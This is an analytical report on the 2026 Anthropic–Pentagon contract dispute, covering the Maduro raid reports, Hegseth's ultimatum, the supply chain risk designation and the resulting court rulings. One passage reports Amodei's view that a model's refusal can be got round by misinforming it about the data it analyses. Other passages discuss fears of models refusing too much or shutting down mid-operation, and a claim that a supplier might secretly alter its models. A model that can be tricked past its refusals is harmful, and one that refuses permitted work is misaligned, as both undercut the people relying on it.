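In the leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying as "straight up lies", according to Lin's order. He argued that models do not refuse reliably and that a user can get round a refusal by misinforming the model about the data it is analysing, RoboRhythms reported. He also pointed out that Hegseth could change the policy on human control by himself. Amodei apologised once the memo was public, Fortune (2026) reported, but these arguments do not depend on his tone. OpenAI's answer to the point about Hegseth was that its contract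 refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. In the published passages, however, the only policy with a date is Directive 3000.09, which appears in a sentence about testing, and the sentence on human control has no date.

The memo reportedly dates from 27 February, so Amodei was attacking the weaker first version of the surveillance terms. Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted a compromise that Anthropic "was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Lewin was describing the terms before the additions of 2 March, so his remark does not show that Anthropic rejected the stronger wording. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic.

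Outsiders still cannot check most of this. Biddle obtained one contract covering OpenAI's classified work, but the government had heavily redacted many of the documents it released. A companion article in The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI that would rarely refuse requests. That is odd because OpenAI relies on safety software to protect its red lines.

More than 330 current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter urging their leaders to follow Anthropic's example, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees on 3 March that they might approve of one military operation and not another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a transcript that Techdirt quoted from CNBC. Amodei had taken much the same public position a few days earlier, writing that Anthropic had "never raised objections to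 particular military operations".

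## The Maduro raid, the ultimatum and the break

Michael did not accept that claim. The operation he meant was apparently the capture of Nicolás Maduro. On 3 January 2026, US forces bombed several sites in Caracas and seized the Venezuelan president and his wife. Venezuela's defence ministry counted 83 dead, according to a news report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Reports of Claude's part in the raid came out six weeks later, when the contract talks were already going badly.

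### What the press reported about Claude

On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article that To Vima (2026) also carried, that the military had used Claude in the operation. The Journal's sources, "people familiar with the matter", said Claude had reached the military through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Axios had two anonymous sources of its own. Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's report. The Pentagon declined to comment, and Anthropic would not say whether anyone had used Claude in any particular operation.

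The Journal did not say what Claude had done, only that customers can use such tools for anything from summarising documents to controlling autonomous drones. A week later, *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, said Claude had helped "plan and execute" the raid, which is more than the Journal had reported.

The Journal also noted that Anthropic's public guidelines forbid using Claude to facilitate violence, but the military worked under a looser policy. Nothing in the reports suggests that the raid broke either of the two restrictions, because it did not involve surveillance of Americans or, as far as anyone has said, a weapon that chose its own targets.

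### What Anthropic asked Palantir

Both sides agree that somebody at Anthropic asked Palantir about the raid afterwards, but they disagree about what the question meant. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the raid had involved its software, "indicating that they might not approve if it was". The NYU centre went further in its summary of the Axios story, writing that Anthropic had contacted Palantir "to raise concerns". Anthropic described the inquiry as routine.

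Michael gave his account on a podcast in early March (Fortune, 2026). He said he had imagined an outage or "some refusal" by the model putting American troops at risk in "the next fight like this one". He took the worry to Hegseth, and it became a "whoa moment" for Pentagon leaders, who saw how much they might depend on one supplier. They did depend on Anthropic, but a supplier's question about a finished operation is poor evidence that it would obstruct the next one, and Anthropic could not have switched Claude off anyway.

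Michael gave fewer details in court. In his declaration of 17 March, he said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while speaking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Judge Lin's order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California does not name the operation or the company, so the link to Maduro and Palantir comes from press reports. Lin found nothing in the government's files to show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, objected on moral or legal grounds, or meant something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and he wrote in his memorandum of 2 March that the contract "clearly permitted" it.

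The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the break that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in that operation. The Pentagon had therefore received, from the head of the company, the explanation that an official who had heard only about the executive's comment could reasonably have wanted.

The raid cannot have started the dispute, because the Pentagon had demanded the "all lawful uses" clause the previous autumn. The Journal had also reported that officials were thinking of cancelling Anthropic's contract before it published its article on the raid. The Palantir exchange gave Michael a vivid example to take to Hegseth, who met Amodei eleven days after the story broke.

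### The meeting on 24 February

Sarah Heck attended the meeting and described it in a sworn declaration, which the government did not contest. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons "understandable". He did not say Claude was unsafe or insecure. But he wanted Anthropic to accept the clause by 5:00 p.m. on Friday, 27 February (press reports gave the time as 5:01), and he made two threats.

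The first was to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk at once. Congress created this power, now section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. The Defense Secretary may exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Before using the power, the secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which measures he considered.

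Hegseth threatened more than section 3252 allows, since the law covers only suppliers to sensitive systems. He said he would also stop Anthropic from working with other federal agencies and with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon.

Hegseth's second threat was to use the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other work. The first Trump administration used it in 2020 to obtain ventilators. Hegseth said the Pentagon might declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the two restrictions.

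Hegseth was threatening either to ban Claude as a danger or to force Anthropic to supply it as a necessity. The two threats could be reconciled if the danger lay entirely in Anthropic's contract terms, because the Pentagon could then remove it by getting rid of either the terms or Claude. But that defence fails once the government says it fears sabotage, because it would make no sense to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the army. The government's lawyers later weakened their case further by telling Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, signing the clause could not have removed the risk, although Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that signing would be enough.

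### From the refusal to the designation

On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on Claude would have six months to phase it out. Trump wrote that Anthropic would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help them.

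In a post on X a little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", ordered the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk, and forbade every company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have made Amazon choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, in which it had invested. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for it. Hegseth also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

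Civilian agencies moved quickly. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's staffing, blocked Claude that same Friday.

Michael's four-page memorandum making the case for the designation was dated Monday, 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced it. The only earlier document offered in support was a contractor's due diligence report of 26 February, and Lin found no evidence in it of the alleged risks. Michael wrote that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had turned into an "unacceptable national security threat". He said the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it claimed an approval role in operations, which Anthropic denies. According to Michael, the company then used the talks for publicity, became "increasingly hostile" in the press and finally questioned the military's use of Claude.

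Pentagon regulations assign this kind of risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who had been negotiating against Anthropic for months, wrote this one instead. He explained in a declaration that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office the job, but Lin noted that nobody had changed the regulation.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and a letter announcing it reached Anthropic on 4 March. The company did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued, according to its appeals court brief (Anthropic, 2026).

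Michael was still trying to make a deal on the morning of 4 March, when he sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here", adding that he was running out of time. The most charitable explanation is that he saw the designation as leverage and expected to drop it once Anthropic signed. That fits an official who cared a great deal about a contract term, but not one who had concluded two days earlier that Anthropic was a hostile company whose software might contain backdoors.

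The Information, a technology news site, published Amodei's leaked staff memo at about the same time; the government's index dates the article 4 March. Amodei attacked OpenAI's deal in the memo and told employees that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept its red lines. The government relied on the memo in court, but the memo cannot explain the designation, because Hegseth had signed the day before the article appeared and nothing in the files suggests that anyone at the Pentagon had seen the memo by then. The memo may have helped end the talks, since the emails Lin cites stop on 4 March, but the arrival of the designation letter could have ended them by itself.

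### Retaliation, or a contract term?

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin heard the case about section 3252 and the two social media posts. The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That act lets an excluded supplier go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

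On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures. The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same measures without those statements.

Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance", "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and Michael had listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for calling it a risk. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any doubt about Anthropic's trustworthiness before the dispute became public. Lin also noted that in April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to deploy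 it.

Some of her evidence is weaker than she suggested. She stressed that the punishment came one day after Amodei's public refusal, but Hegseth had set that date on 24 February, before Amodei refused publicly. She also read Trump's accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the Pentagon as a complaint about public pressure. But in the same sentence Trump said the company wanted to force the military "to obey their Terms of Service", which sounds like a complaint about the contract.

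The government argued that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that trouble began only when Anthropic refused the clause. Lin replied that the Pentagon had tolerated the two restrictions for two years. But for most of that time it had not demanded their removal, so a change in policy could explain the difference.

Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, and her best evidence is the breadth of the measures. A department that objected only to a contract term could have stopped using Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. It had no need to drive Anthropic out of civilian agencies or frighten away its private customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the measures. The government might also have wanted to make an example of a supplier that said no, while it was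 pressing other AI companies to accept the same clause. The posts support both explanations.

In April, three D.C. Circuit judges declined to suspend the second designation and called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for it. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprinted the order.

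On 25 September 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the Pentagon had excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. Defense News reported that he and Judge Neomi Rao considered the exclusion a reasonable response and rejected the claim of retaliation.

Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Michael described a similar fear after the Maduro raid. The fear is reasonable for a model trained to refuse too much, but it has less to do with the two restrictions, which existed only in writing. The majority nevertheless left it to the Defense Secretary to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC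 v. United States Department of War*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply chain risk. At the oral argument in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation.

The two courts were partly answering different questions. Section 3252 requires a risk from an "adversary", while the 2018 act covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company. Lin also had to judge Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain. The majority's explanation of that exclusion, that Hegseth did what he had said he would do if Anthropic refused, is quite persuasive, but it does not account for the rest of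 what the government did that week.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government would probably appeal Lin's ruling. The government had already appealed her March preliminary injunction, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the designation under the 2018 act remains in force, but the one under section 3252 does not. Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and the Pentagon has said it no longer uses Claude.
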